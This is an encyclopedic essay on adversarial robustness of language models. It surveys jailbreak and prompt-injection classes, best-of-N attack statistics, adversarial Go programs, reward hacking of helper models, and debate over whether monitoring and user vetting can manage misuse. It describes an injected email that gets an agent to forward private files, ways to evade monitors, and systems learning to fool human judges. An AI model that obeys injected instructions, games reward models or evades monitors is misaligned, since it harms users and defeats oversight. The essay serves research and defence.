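# Adversarial robustness of large language models as a neglected part of safety work

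## What adversarial robustness means for a language model

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps to its intended behaviour when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. For a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the intended behaviour includes refusing to help with serious crimes and obeying its user rather than a stranger. Developers train models to do both, and also add safeguards around the model, such as classifiers (separate models or detectors that flag harmful inputs, outputs or internal activity), monitoring and account controls.

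Robustness is hard because a model's worst-case behaviour can be much worse than its average behaviour. Suppose a model refuses 99% of the harmful requests in a test set. It fails one time in a hundred for people who ask at random. But an attacker who finds a phrasing that falls in the other 1% can use it every time, so for her the failure rate is close to 100%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes image classifiers with better-than-human accuracy that an attacker could push down to the level of random guessing, and treats robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary performance.

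### The worst case as a formula

Researchers first made this idea exact for image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category. Ordinary training looks for the settings that make errors small on average. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[W_{\theta}(x,y)\big],\qquad W_{\theta}(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

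Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, 𝒟 is the distribution of labelled pictures that the classifier has to handle, and 𝔼 is the average over that distribution. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are θ. The loss *L* grows as the classifier's answer departs from the correct label. A change to the picture is δ, 𝒮 is the set of changes that the attacker may make, and *W* is the largest loss that any of those changes can cause. For each picture, the attacker picks the allowed change that causes the largest loss. Training then looks for the parameters that minimize the average of these losses, whereas ordinary training has no inner maximum and minimizes the average loss on the unaltered pictures.

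A common choice of 𝒮 lets the attacker shift every pixel by a tiny amount, say 8/255 of the brightness range. A person would hardly notice, so the correct label stays the same and any change in the classifier's answer is an error. A worst-case loss close to zero guarantees that no change in 𝒮 fools the model, but changes outside 𝒮 still might. Low worst-case loss is hard to achieve. The best networks that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under the strongest attacks they tried, and only 46% on a standard set of small colour photographs.

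### What breaks when the input is text

Neither 𝒮 nor *y* has an obvious counterpart for a chat model. With pictures, the task itself limits the attacker, because if he turns a cat into a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of the field, note that harmful output from a chat model is a failure whatever the input was. The attacker is therefore not confined to small edits of an original text, and can write ten pages, change language or invent a story. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter its parameters, he can also retrain it. Yet some inputs that produce harmful text are too trivial to count, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage, which gives the user nothing new. Where to draw the line is a matter of judgement, and studies differ.

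There is no single correct output either. A refusal can take countless forms, and a harmful answer may be detailed, vague or simply wrong. Researchers therefore replace the loss with a verdict. In the notation of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of work on jailbreaks, an attack succeeds when

$$\mathrm{Judge}\big(M(T(P_{\mathrm{harm}})),\ P_{\mathrm{harm}}\big)=\text{true}$$

where *P*<sub>harm</sub> is a request that the model *M* would normally refuse, and *T* is whatever the attacker does to rewrite it. The judge compares the response with the original request, because the rewritten one may hide what the attacker is after. In practice the judge is usually another language model, and it can be wrong.

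Unlike the first formula, the second puts no bound on *T*, and its yes-or-no verdict gives a search algorithm no gradient to follow. Nobody can compute the worst case for a chat model, so researchers can only report the worst that particular attackers have found. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect a strong model or a weak attacker.

### Who attacks, and who gets hurt

A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access, skill and money they have. Access varies most. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish an attacker who can inspect the model's parameters, one who sees only the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and one who sees only the finished text. They also assume the attacker has plenty of computing power because, by a standard taken from cryptography,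 a defence is not secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome it in a day. Xu and colleagues limit the attacker more and rule out retraining the model. A company with a consumer chatbot might worry mostly about an amateur with a free account and a few hours. A model that resists that amateur can still fail against the attacker Nasr and colleagues describe.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The attacker is the user, and the people at risk are usually third parties. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) distinguishes a model's one-off toxic remark from what he calls a universal jailbreak, a recipe that consistently gets harmful and accurate information out of a model. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, though studies set different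 thresholds for "most". Universal jailbreaks matter much more because a dangerous project, such as making a weapon, takes many questions, and a trick that works once is little help.

In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. The main targets are agents, which are models that act for a user by browsing, sending messages or running code. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise her inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward her private files. If the agent complies, she is harmed even though she did nothing wrong. Anthropic notes in its system card for its model Claude Opus 4.5 (the report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards published at its release in late 2025) that such attacks scale well. A single planted page can compromise any agent that reads it, and the attacker doesn't need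 to know who the victims are.

Writers use "prompt injection" in different ways. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, complained that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) for the US standards agency NIST, applies it to attacks by both users and outsiders, and adds "indirect" when the attacker controls outside material. Willison's narrower use is clearer because the two attacks need different remedies. A company can suspend a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks, but the user in a prompt injection is the victim, so suspending their account would protect nobody.

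Attacks of either sort can be static or adaptive. A static attack is fixed in advance, and many tests reuse old attacks that once worked on some other model. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted against the particular defence under test. Nasr and colleagues tried both on two defences against prompt injection that make the user's own request stand out from the untrusted material. On a standard set of agent tasks, static attacks had an attack success rate (the share of attacks that succeed, or of harmful goals that an attack achieves) as low as 1%, counted over the attack scenarios. With an automated search adapted to each defence, the rate was above 95% for both. A static test shows whether old attacks still work, but real attackers can also use new ones.

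### The main classes of attack

Framing attacks state the harmful request openly but change its apparent purpose. The attacker presents it as fiction, research or official business, or asks the model to play a character who would answer. Obfuscation attacks disguise the request in a form the model can still interpret, for instance by encoding it, using an uncommon language or scattering the sensitive words. Other attacks rely on length, either burying the request in a very long input or spreading it over a conversation that moves gradually towards the goal while each turn looks harmless.

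In automated search, a program, often a second language model, proposes inputs, scores the responses and keeps the inputs that work best. If it has access to the target model's parameters, it can also calculate which changes to the input look promising. For images, such programs soon outperformed any human attacker. For language models, Nasr and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, automated methods were slow and unreliable, and expert humans routinely beat them. That may change as the language models used to run the search improve. Most of the published methods that Xu and colleagues surveyed need no more access than any customer has.

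*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the standard two-part explanation of why safety training leaves models open to these attacks. The first part is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a request in which refusing conflicts with the other two aims. Framing works largely this way. The second part is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the training that gives a model its general abilities, so the model can interpret some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. Attackers use obfuscation to find such inputs.

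Wei and colleagues tested the explanation on 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming (authorized attacks meant to find a system's weaknesses). With added instructions that discouraged refusal, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, complied with 25% of the requests. When the researchers inverted the instructions, it complied with none. GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable to an encoding attack, which succeeded on 34% of the requests. The same attack succeeded on only 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, because that model mostly could not make sense of the encoded text.

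Training against known attacks helped only against those attacks. Claude v1.3 resisted role-play almost completely, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, yet at least one of 28 attacks succeeded for each of the 32 requests. These are old models, and the evidence for the explanation is indirect because the researchers could not see how the companies had trained them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses the explanation, applying mismatched generalisation to compound attacks. Its hypothesis is that techniques a model withstands individually can succeed together because safety training did not cover the combination.

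### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can try again. Suppose each try succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that one try fails is 0.99, and the chance that a hundred in a row fail is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

or about 63%. With 500 tries it is above 99%.

An attacker can sometimes succeed just by repeating a request, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test that sent a model the same harmful requests many times. The measured success rate was 100% of the harmful goals with a crude check that looked only for refusal phrases, 50% with a stricter automated grader, and 42% with an informal reading by hand. Even the lowest figure means that one refusal is weak evidence of how the model will answer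 the same request next time.

Still, the 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts are not. Anthropic reports that an adaptive prompt injection tool succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks 0.7% of the time with one attempt and 17.5% of the time with 200, with the model's extended reasoning switched off and no extra safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, the rate after 200 would have been about 75%. The same pattern appears in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred, while independent attempts would give roughly 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

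The main reason is probably that some requests are harder than others. If a model always answers one of a hundred harmful requests and never answers the other 99, the average success rate per try is 1%, as in the textbook case, but a hundred tries at each request will still get only one of them answered. Real models fall somewhere between this case and the textbook one. A run of failures is evidence that the request is a hard one, so the next try is less likely to succeed than the average try.

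Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a formula. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success per try, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the interval from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For a large number of tries *N*, the share of requests on which at least one try succeeds is then approximately

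$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A small α means that many requests have a chance very close to zero, and then success grows slowly with *N*. Take α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation. The average chance per try is about 9%. If every request had exactly that chance, a hundred tries would succeed on practically all of them. With the beta distribution they succeed on about 73%, and a thousand tries on about 89%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives the same kind of explanation for the slow growth that other researchers had measured: for any one request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially, but the very hard requests stretch out the average.

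A single-try success rate can therefore rank attacks wrongly. Feng and colleagues compared two methods of attacking GPT-4.1-mini, one that makes random surface changes to a request and one that uses a language model to write attacks. The random changes did worse on the first try but had overtaken the other method by the fifteenth.

Attempts can fail to be independent in other ways. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment whose many recorded tries were one attempt replicated. Extra tries only raise the chance of success if the attack or the target varies. An adaptive attacker learns from each refusal, so later tries can be better than earlier ones. And a company that watches its accounts may stop the attacker at the tenth try. The textbook figure can be too high or too low, depending on which of these effects is largest.

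### History to 2023

Research on adversarial robustness began before chatbots, with studies in the early 2000s of how spammers evade filters. The modern work dates from 2013, when two groups showed that small deliberate changes to an input could make machine-learning classifiers, including deep neural networks, give the wrong answer. Over the next decade researchers proposed many defences, and others regularly broke them with variants of simple, well-known attacks. Users began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media as soon as OpenAI released it in late 2022, the year prompt injection also got its name. In 2023 Zou and colleagues applied automated methods from image research to chat models. They ran their search on open-weight models and found attacks that also worked on closed ones. That December, in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues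 (2023) described robustness as "vastly unsolved". They blamed faulty tests that had made new defences look stronger than they were, and they expected an arms race over chat models.

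## The view that robustness is neglected safety work

By the end of 2023, several safety researchers had argued that their field gave adversarial robustness too little attention. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) made it one of four priorities, alongside monitoring, alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and protecting the wider systems in which AI operates. They wrote that defences were "struggling to keep pace with attacks".

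They objected partly because most research concerned tiny changes to images, whereas someone who writes malware to get past a detector doesn't care whether it resembles a harmless program. They also wanted the work to start early, because safety is hard to add to a finished design. The early internet was built without security in mind, and decades of patches have not made up for it. They also doubted that competing companies would do enough of the work unprompted.

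### The argument from misuse

O'Gara (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*, bases the argument on what a malicious user could do. Suppose a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and anyone with a subscription can use it. The amateur can't get that guidance if the model reliably refuses, but a working jailbreak makes it available to the amateur and to everyone else who copies the jailbreak. Each new dangerous capability then becomes available to anyone, unless safeguards improve too.

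The argument depends on four premises: that misuse of AI could cause a catastrophe, that attackers can break current safeguards, that this weakness won't disappear by itself, and that research can reduce it.

In 2023 the premise about catastrophe was partly a forecast. O'Gara cited an MIT exercise in which undergraduates used jailbroken chatbots for an hour and got the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, with advice on producing them. O'Gara accepted that models then lacked key information about biological weapons and might be no more useful than a search engine. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told the US Congress that he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years.

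The evidence that attackers could break safeguards was firmer. The attacks that Zou and colleagues found by automated search succeeded in 46.9% of attempts on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. A different method, which got the model to adopt a persona, drew harmful answers 42.5% of the time from GPT-4 and 61.0% from Claude 2. Testing with the automated search alone would therefore have made Claude 2 look nearly safe.

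O'Gara argues that the weakness won't disappear by itself, citing a decade of work on image classifiers. The best of them still failed on three in ten small photographs under a limited attack. Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, trained a classifier to catch descriptions of injury in fiction and repeatedly attacked it to find and fix its mistakes. Afterwards, a researcher with rewriting tools could still find a blatant failure in about 40 minutes.

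The least secure premise is that research can help. O'Gara supports it by pointing out that some methods, such as training on attacks, had made image classifiers measurably harder to fool, and that few people had yet studied language models. O'Gara adds that a defence can be worth having even if it doesn't stop everyone, because most people can't invent attacks. They can copy published ones, though, so such a defence helps only if a company blocks published attacks quickly.

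The argument applies only to models that a company keeps on its own servers, because attackers can retrain open-weight models. Robustness therefore matters most while the models on company servers are the more dangerous ones. O'Gara also presents robustness as one layer of protection, alongside measures such as removing hazardous material from the training data, making companies legally liable and improving biosecurity. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* replies that other measures could suffice, although robust models would make managing misuse notably easier.

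O'Gara answered that monitoring needs robustness too, because paying people to read everything costs too much. If a user sends ten messages a day and a reviewer who earns $5 an hour spends 15 seconds on each, reviewing that user's messages costs $6.25 a month, nearly a third of a $20 subscription. An automated monitor is far cheaper, but it is another model that an attacker could fool.

### The argument from alignment

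*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, is mainly about AI systems, rather than people, as attackers. Most plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on other models, which FAR.AI calls helpers, to train or check the main system. A common helper is the reward model, which developers train on people's ratings to predict how much people would like a given answer. Developers then train the main system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

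Like any neural network, the reward model makes errors. Write *R*(*y*) for how good an answer *y* really is and *e*(*y*) for the reward model's error, so that the score is their sum. Training the main system then amounts to a search for

$$\max_{y}\ \big[R(y)+e(y)\big]$$

Even if *e* is small on average, the search favours answers for which *e* is large and positive, much as a human attacker looks for the rare phrasing that a model fails to refuse. The main system need not plan to deceive anyone, because the training process does the searching. The developers may not notice, because the score they watch goes up.

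Hendrycks and colleagues had made the same point in 2021 and urged researchers to test learned reward functions regularly for loopholes. FAR.AI offers some evidence of the problem. Reward models for text give high scores to some gibberish, so developers penalise the main system for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Systems can also learn to fool human judges. In one experiment, a system trained on people's ratings learned to look as if it were grasping an object when it was not.

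The risk depends on what developers use the helper for. FAR.AI rates it as high when the helper's scores train the main system. It rates the risk as low to medium for systems that learn by imitating people, since they gain little from fooling a helper, and for tools that only inspect a system. Inspection tools still carry some risk because a company that has spent heavily on a system will probably respond to a failed check by adjusting the training and checking again, rather than scrapping the system. It may end up with a system that passes only because the tool can't detect its flaws.

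However, a reward model only has to withstand the training that developers do before they next update it, and they can collect fresh human ratings as they go. FAR.AI accepts that this helps as long as people notice the errors in time. Developers can also avoid needing a reward model by using direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that trains the main system directly on people's recorded preferences. Neither remedy helps much when the work is too difficult for people to judge, because AI helpers then have to judge it.

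FAR.AI's subjective guess in March 2023 was that researchers had a 20% chance of solving robustness before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy), a 45% chance of solving it afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it. Solving it meant only that nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

### Go programs that weak players can beat

If robustness came automatically with greater ability, neither argument would call for special effort. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They expected KataGo to be unusually hard to exploit because it plays far better than any human and learned by playing against itself, so it has always faced an opponent trying to win.

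The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves, but it could consult a copy of KataGo's network to predict the replies. An early version, trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, or looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. Once KataGo had a simple rule against early passing, this adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

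Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's computing. This adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It worked with or without the patch. Against the unpatched program, its results were:

| KataGo's search per move (steps) | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
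| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so more search is not a practical fix.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only because KataGo badly misjudges one kind of position. A Go expert on the team learned to exploit the same weakness by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

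KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions of this kind. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but after further training against the new version, it won 47% of games with KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to defend Go programs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was KataGo's own adversarial training, which had more than doubled by May 2024. A newly trained adversary still won 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. The second was nine rounds in which a defender and an adversary took turns training against each other. The final defender could beat every earlier adversary, but the last adversary, trained with 26% as much computing as the defender, won 42% of games against it at the same search depth. The third was a strong Go program that used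 a vision transformer, in case the design of KataGo's network caused the weakness. It lost 78% of games to an adversary at that depth.

The defences did increase the computing needed for attacks. One new adversary won 81% of games against the defender from the nine-round contest when that defender searched 512 steps per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. They suggest that a Go program might become fully robust if researchers could train it on a large and varied enough set of attacks.

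The Go results show that superhuman ability does not guarantee robustness, but they are weaker evidence about how language models will fare. The ring-capturing adversary trained for the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, and nobody was monitoring for suspicious behaviour, which a chatbot company can do. On the other hand, a Go program should be easier to defend than a chatbot, because its opponent has only a limited set of legal moves, while a chatbot's user can type anything.

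*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a similar contest between language models, with more encouraging results. An attacking model earns reward for making other models fail, for instance by prompt injection. A varied group of defenders earn reward for resisting the attack while still completing their original tasks, so they gain nothing by refusing everything. The defenders' resistance to prompt injection rose fairly steadily during training, as measured in tests kept separate from it. Tseng and colleagues' nine-round defender also did well until they trained a new adversary against the finished program, and the *GPT-Red* defenders would need the same test.

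### Neglected by whom?

Academic machine learning has not neglected robustness. O'Gara mentions thousands of papers over a decade, and FAR.AI rates the field's neglectedness as low, calling it "relatively crowded". Both found too little work on the systems that matter most for safety, such as large language models, and on attackers who can do more than make small edits to inputs. Much research on jailbreaks has appeared since, but nobody seems to have counted it separately from the older work on images.

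The AI safety community, meaning the researchers who worry mainly about catastrophic risks from AI, is much smaller. FAR.AI wrote in a footnote that this community had given robustness comparatively little attention. In the comments on the misuse post, O'Gara worried that the community concentrated on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that are too hard for people to judge). Yet O'Gara thought robustness should make up no more than 5% or 10% of safety-focused research. FAR.AI was keener on alignment methods that still work when some of the AI systems they rely on fail, which it considered highly neglected. Both thought robustness deserved a place in the field, but neither wanted to make it the top priority.

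By 2025 robustness had a place in safety work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 100 full-time staff were working on safeguards such as classifiers and monitors. Another estimate from that year put all of technical AI safety at about 600 full-time staff, which would mean about a sixth of them worked on safeguards. The two estimates may draw the field's boundaries differently, but the field would need more than 1,000 people for that share to fall below 10%.

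Those 100 people may not be doing quite what the critics had in mind. The survey classes their work as engineering aimed at the average case, whereas O'Gara and FAR.AI wanted research on the worst case. The 600-person estimate doesn't separate the two, because it groups robustness with other subjects in a miscellaneous category. So nobody seems to know how many safety researchers work on making the models themselves robust.

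Funders had also taken an interest. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety research, planned to spend roughly $40 million on technical safety over five months. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* lists adversarial machine learning first among its groups of topics. In a guide to its 21 research areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) starred the topics it was especially eager to fund, the first of which is jailbreaks. The call is evidence of what Open Philanthropy wanted to support, but it doesn't show how much money robustness research eventually received.

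Companies' spending on robustness is the hardest to establish, because no leading AI company appears to publish a budget for it. The nearest substitute is a count of papers. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Ten of them (13%) were mainly about robustness. Only improving human feedback (39%) and interpretability (24%) had more papers.

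The 13% figure may be too high or too low for adversarial robustness. Delaney and colleagues defined robustness to include reliability in unusual situations where nobody is attacking, so the share for adversarial work may be lower. But they suspected that robustness was even less neglected than the count implied, because publishing research on defences could help attackers, which gives companies a reason to keep it secret. They left robustness off their list of areas that companies were likely to keep ignoring, which were small-scale demonstrations of misbehaving models, safety among interacting AI systems, and systems designed to be safe from the start. Their figures are also more than two years old, and large projects such as *GPT-Red* suggest that spending has grown since.

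O'Gara's charge, however, was about the companies' products, and was that in 2023 they seemed "okay with the fact that their models can be made to misbehave". A company can publish good research on robustness and still sell a model that is easy to jailbreak, because strong safeguards cost money and annoy customers. How well a company's models on sale withstand attack is therefore better evidence on that charge than its research.

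## The view that misuse can be managed without robust models

O'Gara's argument relies on a model's refusals to stop an amateur from building a weapon. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied in the comments that a company has other ways to stop the amateur. He later expanded the reply into a post, which Redwood published, with contributions from his colleague Buck Shlegeris. Since a serious project takes many questions, the company can end it by catching the user at any point. Greenblatt argues in the post that this could work even if dangerous future models are no more robust than Claude 2 and GPT-4 were. He wasn't sure companies would take the necessary steps unprompted. The plan also covers only models that a company hosts, and he thought the most dangerous models should not have open weights until the world had strong defences against biological weapons.

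### Why biology and hacking need different plans

Greenblatt imagines biological misuse as the work of a small team that lacks top expertise and gets stuck partway. A model helps the team by giving many hours of advice that human experts would refuse to give. He assumes this takes hundreds of queries, possibly thousands. One success could be catastrophic, so the AI company has to catch almost every such team, but it gets hundreds of chances to catch each one.

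Hacking already employs thousands or tens of thousands of people. Unless a model is far better than they are, it does harm mainly by making their labour cheaper, so the damage grows with the volume of use. Greenblatt suggests that keeping the damage under $100 million might only require keeping malicious queries under 100,000, or $1,000 of damage per query. A company can therefore miss many malicious queries as long as it limits the total.

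A company can also leave virology out of a model's training data without making the model much less useful to most customers. But hacking uses the same skills as ordinary programming, so Greenblatt expected a company's main model to be able to help with cybercrime whatever the company did.

The query estimate for hacking is out of date, because one instruction can now start a long operation. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would probably be harder to attack, but a limit of 100,000 such instructions would still be far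 too high.

### Restricting who can ask

For biology, Greenblatt suggests that the company offer two models. The company trains the general model on data that leaves out the dangerous parts of biology, and checks that its knowledge of the subject is weak. For customers who need more, the company trains a copy on the missing material and offers it as a separate service. Customers have to show something like a passport, which makes it hard to open several accounts and easier to prosecute anyone who misuses one. The service might cost five times as much, to pay for monitoring and discourage casual use. The company could also reject any query that isn't recognisably about biology, to stop users from extracting the information in a disguised form that the monitors don't understand.

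Companies have since adopted parts of this, usually by relaxing safeguards for customers they have vetted. Anthropic can exempt approved organisations from its biology classifiers, and OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber in early 2026. Anthropic went further that spring by offering Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations through a security programme, Project Glasswing. It considered the model too powerful for general release, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Outsiders can't easily judge how well such vetting works, because an attacker who passes it looks like any other customer.

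Vetting also doesn't stop attackers who use somebody else's account. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to get into its hosted AI service and reselling the access along with instructions for making harmful images. A passport check would have approved the customers whose credentials were stolen. Banning their accounts would have punished the victims, and the group could have looked for more credentials. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) call for more research on proving users' identities and detecting when one person controls many accounts in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*.

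Some customers can also retrain a hosted model on their own data. Greenblatt worried that they could teach the model dangerous knowledge that the monitors lacked, and suggested allowing retraining only under large corporate contracts. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports a simpler problem, that retraining could make GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro comply with harmful requests.

### Catching misuse after the fact

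On the biology service, automated monitors would score every query and response for signs of bioterrorism or jailbreaking, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. Anyone the experts caught would lose access permanently. The company would report suspected bioterrorists to the FBI and consider suing them and banning their close associates, at least temporarily.

The monitors can be quite unreliable. Suppose experts can read only 0.1% of queries, and at that threshold the monitors flag a skilled attacker's query just 5% of the time. If the weapon takes 100 queries, the chance of catching the attacker before the last one is

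$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 0.994$$

or 99.4%. Repetition favoured the attacker when a single successful jailbreak was enough, but here it favours the company, which has to notice only one query.

Expert review is also affordable. If an expert costs $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each query reviewed, reading one query in a thousand adds one cent to the cost of each query. Monitoring someone who sends ten messages a day would cost about $3 a month, compared with O'Gara's $6.25 for having low-paid reviewers skim everything.

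With many attackers, though, one may succeed by chance. If 200 people tried, each with a 0.6% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 70%. Greenblatt proposes setting a limit in advance, so that if the FBI had more than, say, three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the company's models, the company would have to shut down the service or spend much more on monitoring.

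A more serious problem is that the 99.4% figure is correct only if each query has an independent chance of being flagged. Suppose instead that the monitors always detect the methods used by 5% of attackers and never detect those used by the rest. The average query still has a 5% chance of being flagged, but the company catches only 5% of the attackers, however many queries they send. A reusable technique that fools the monitors as well as the model would have this effect.

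Greenblatt's main defence is to stop attackers from finding such a technique by trial and error. The company would use several monitors built on different models and training data. Some would receive only the user's message or only the response, and others would receive a paraphrase or a version with parts missing. Hiding information makes a monitor harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary queries. An attacker would have to get past all the monitors without knowing which had flagged him, and he could lose his account after a failed experiment. The company could also block moderately suspicious queries or send them to a weaker model. It could do this for perhaps 2% of all queries, when experts can read only 0.2%. However, an attacker who sees a block learns that he was detected, which helps him improve.

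He also proposed a test in which a red team with experts in biology and language models would learn the outline of the defences and could practise on a replica. The defences would pass if the team was very likely to be caught while getting through about 50 varied bioterrorism queries. O'Gara accepted that the monitors of 2023 could probably reach the 5% detection rate, but pointed out that nobody had publicly built or tested the whole system, and that new attacks might make detection harder.

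FAR.AI has since reported, in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, that it helped OpenAI test GPT-5 and got past all of its real-time safeguards, even though they protected better against chemical and biological misuse than those of earlier models. OpenAI dealt with the weakness before release. Because FAR.AI was working with OpenAI, it did not face the account bans that Greenblatt's plan depends on. A determined team can therefore get past all the automatic safeguards, but it is unclear whether an ordinary customer could find the method before being banned.

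Misuse is easier to detect by reviewing an account afterwards than by monitoring it in real time. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that an account's history may contain hundreds of queries, and that an attack that has already happened may be evidence of intent. But they complained that companies disclosed too little for anyone to know how well such monitoring worked.

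Companies have published more cases since, including some in which they acted too late to prevent harm. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers posed as security testers and split the work into tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and alerted victims, but the hackers had already broken into a few of the targets. That may count as a partial success by Greenblatt's standard for cybercrime, which is to limit the total damage, but an equally late response to a biological weapon would not. Such reports also can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because they cover only the attackers the companies caught.

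Detecting misuse after the fact also works less well if a few answers are enough to do harm. In the comments under *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, the LessWrong version of Greenblatt's post, one reader supported his measures for the near term but doubted they would last. The reader argued that a model better than any human expert might make real progress on a weapon in a handful of queries. It would also attract attacks from governments, which have little reason to attack a model no better than the experts they can hire. Another commenter thought this might happen only after AI had transformed the world, but made an exception for specialised biology tools, for which a human could perhaps screen every request. Greenblatt had acknowledged that between one and 30 very good answers might be dangerous. He doubted they would help an attacker much, but thought the disagreement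 could depend on this point.

### Patching quickly

Greenblatt also suggested an automated system that reads jailbreaking forums, tries the latest methods and generates training examples for the classifiers. A person would approve each update, because attackers might otherwise post fake jailbreaks to corrupt the training data. The company could then search recent queries to find people who had already used the same technique.

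Wang, Knight and colleagues think companies can patch many single-message jailbreaks this way, because these tend to exploit isolated faults. They expect attacks spread over several messages to be harder to patch, since the user has more ways to steer the model. Models trained to resist single-message attacks have remained highly vulnerable to multi-message ones.

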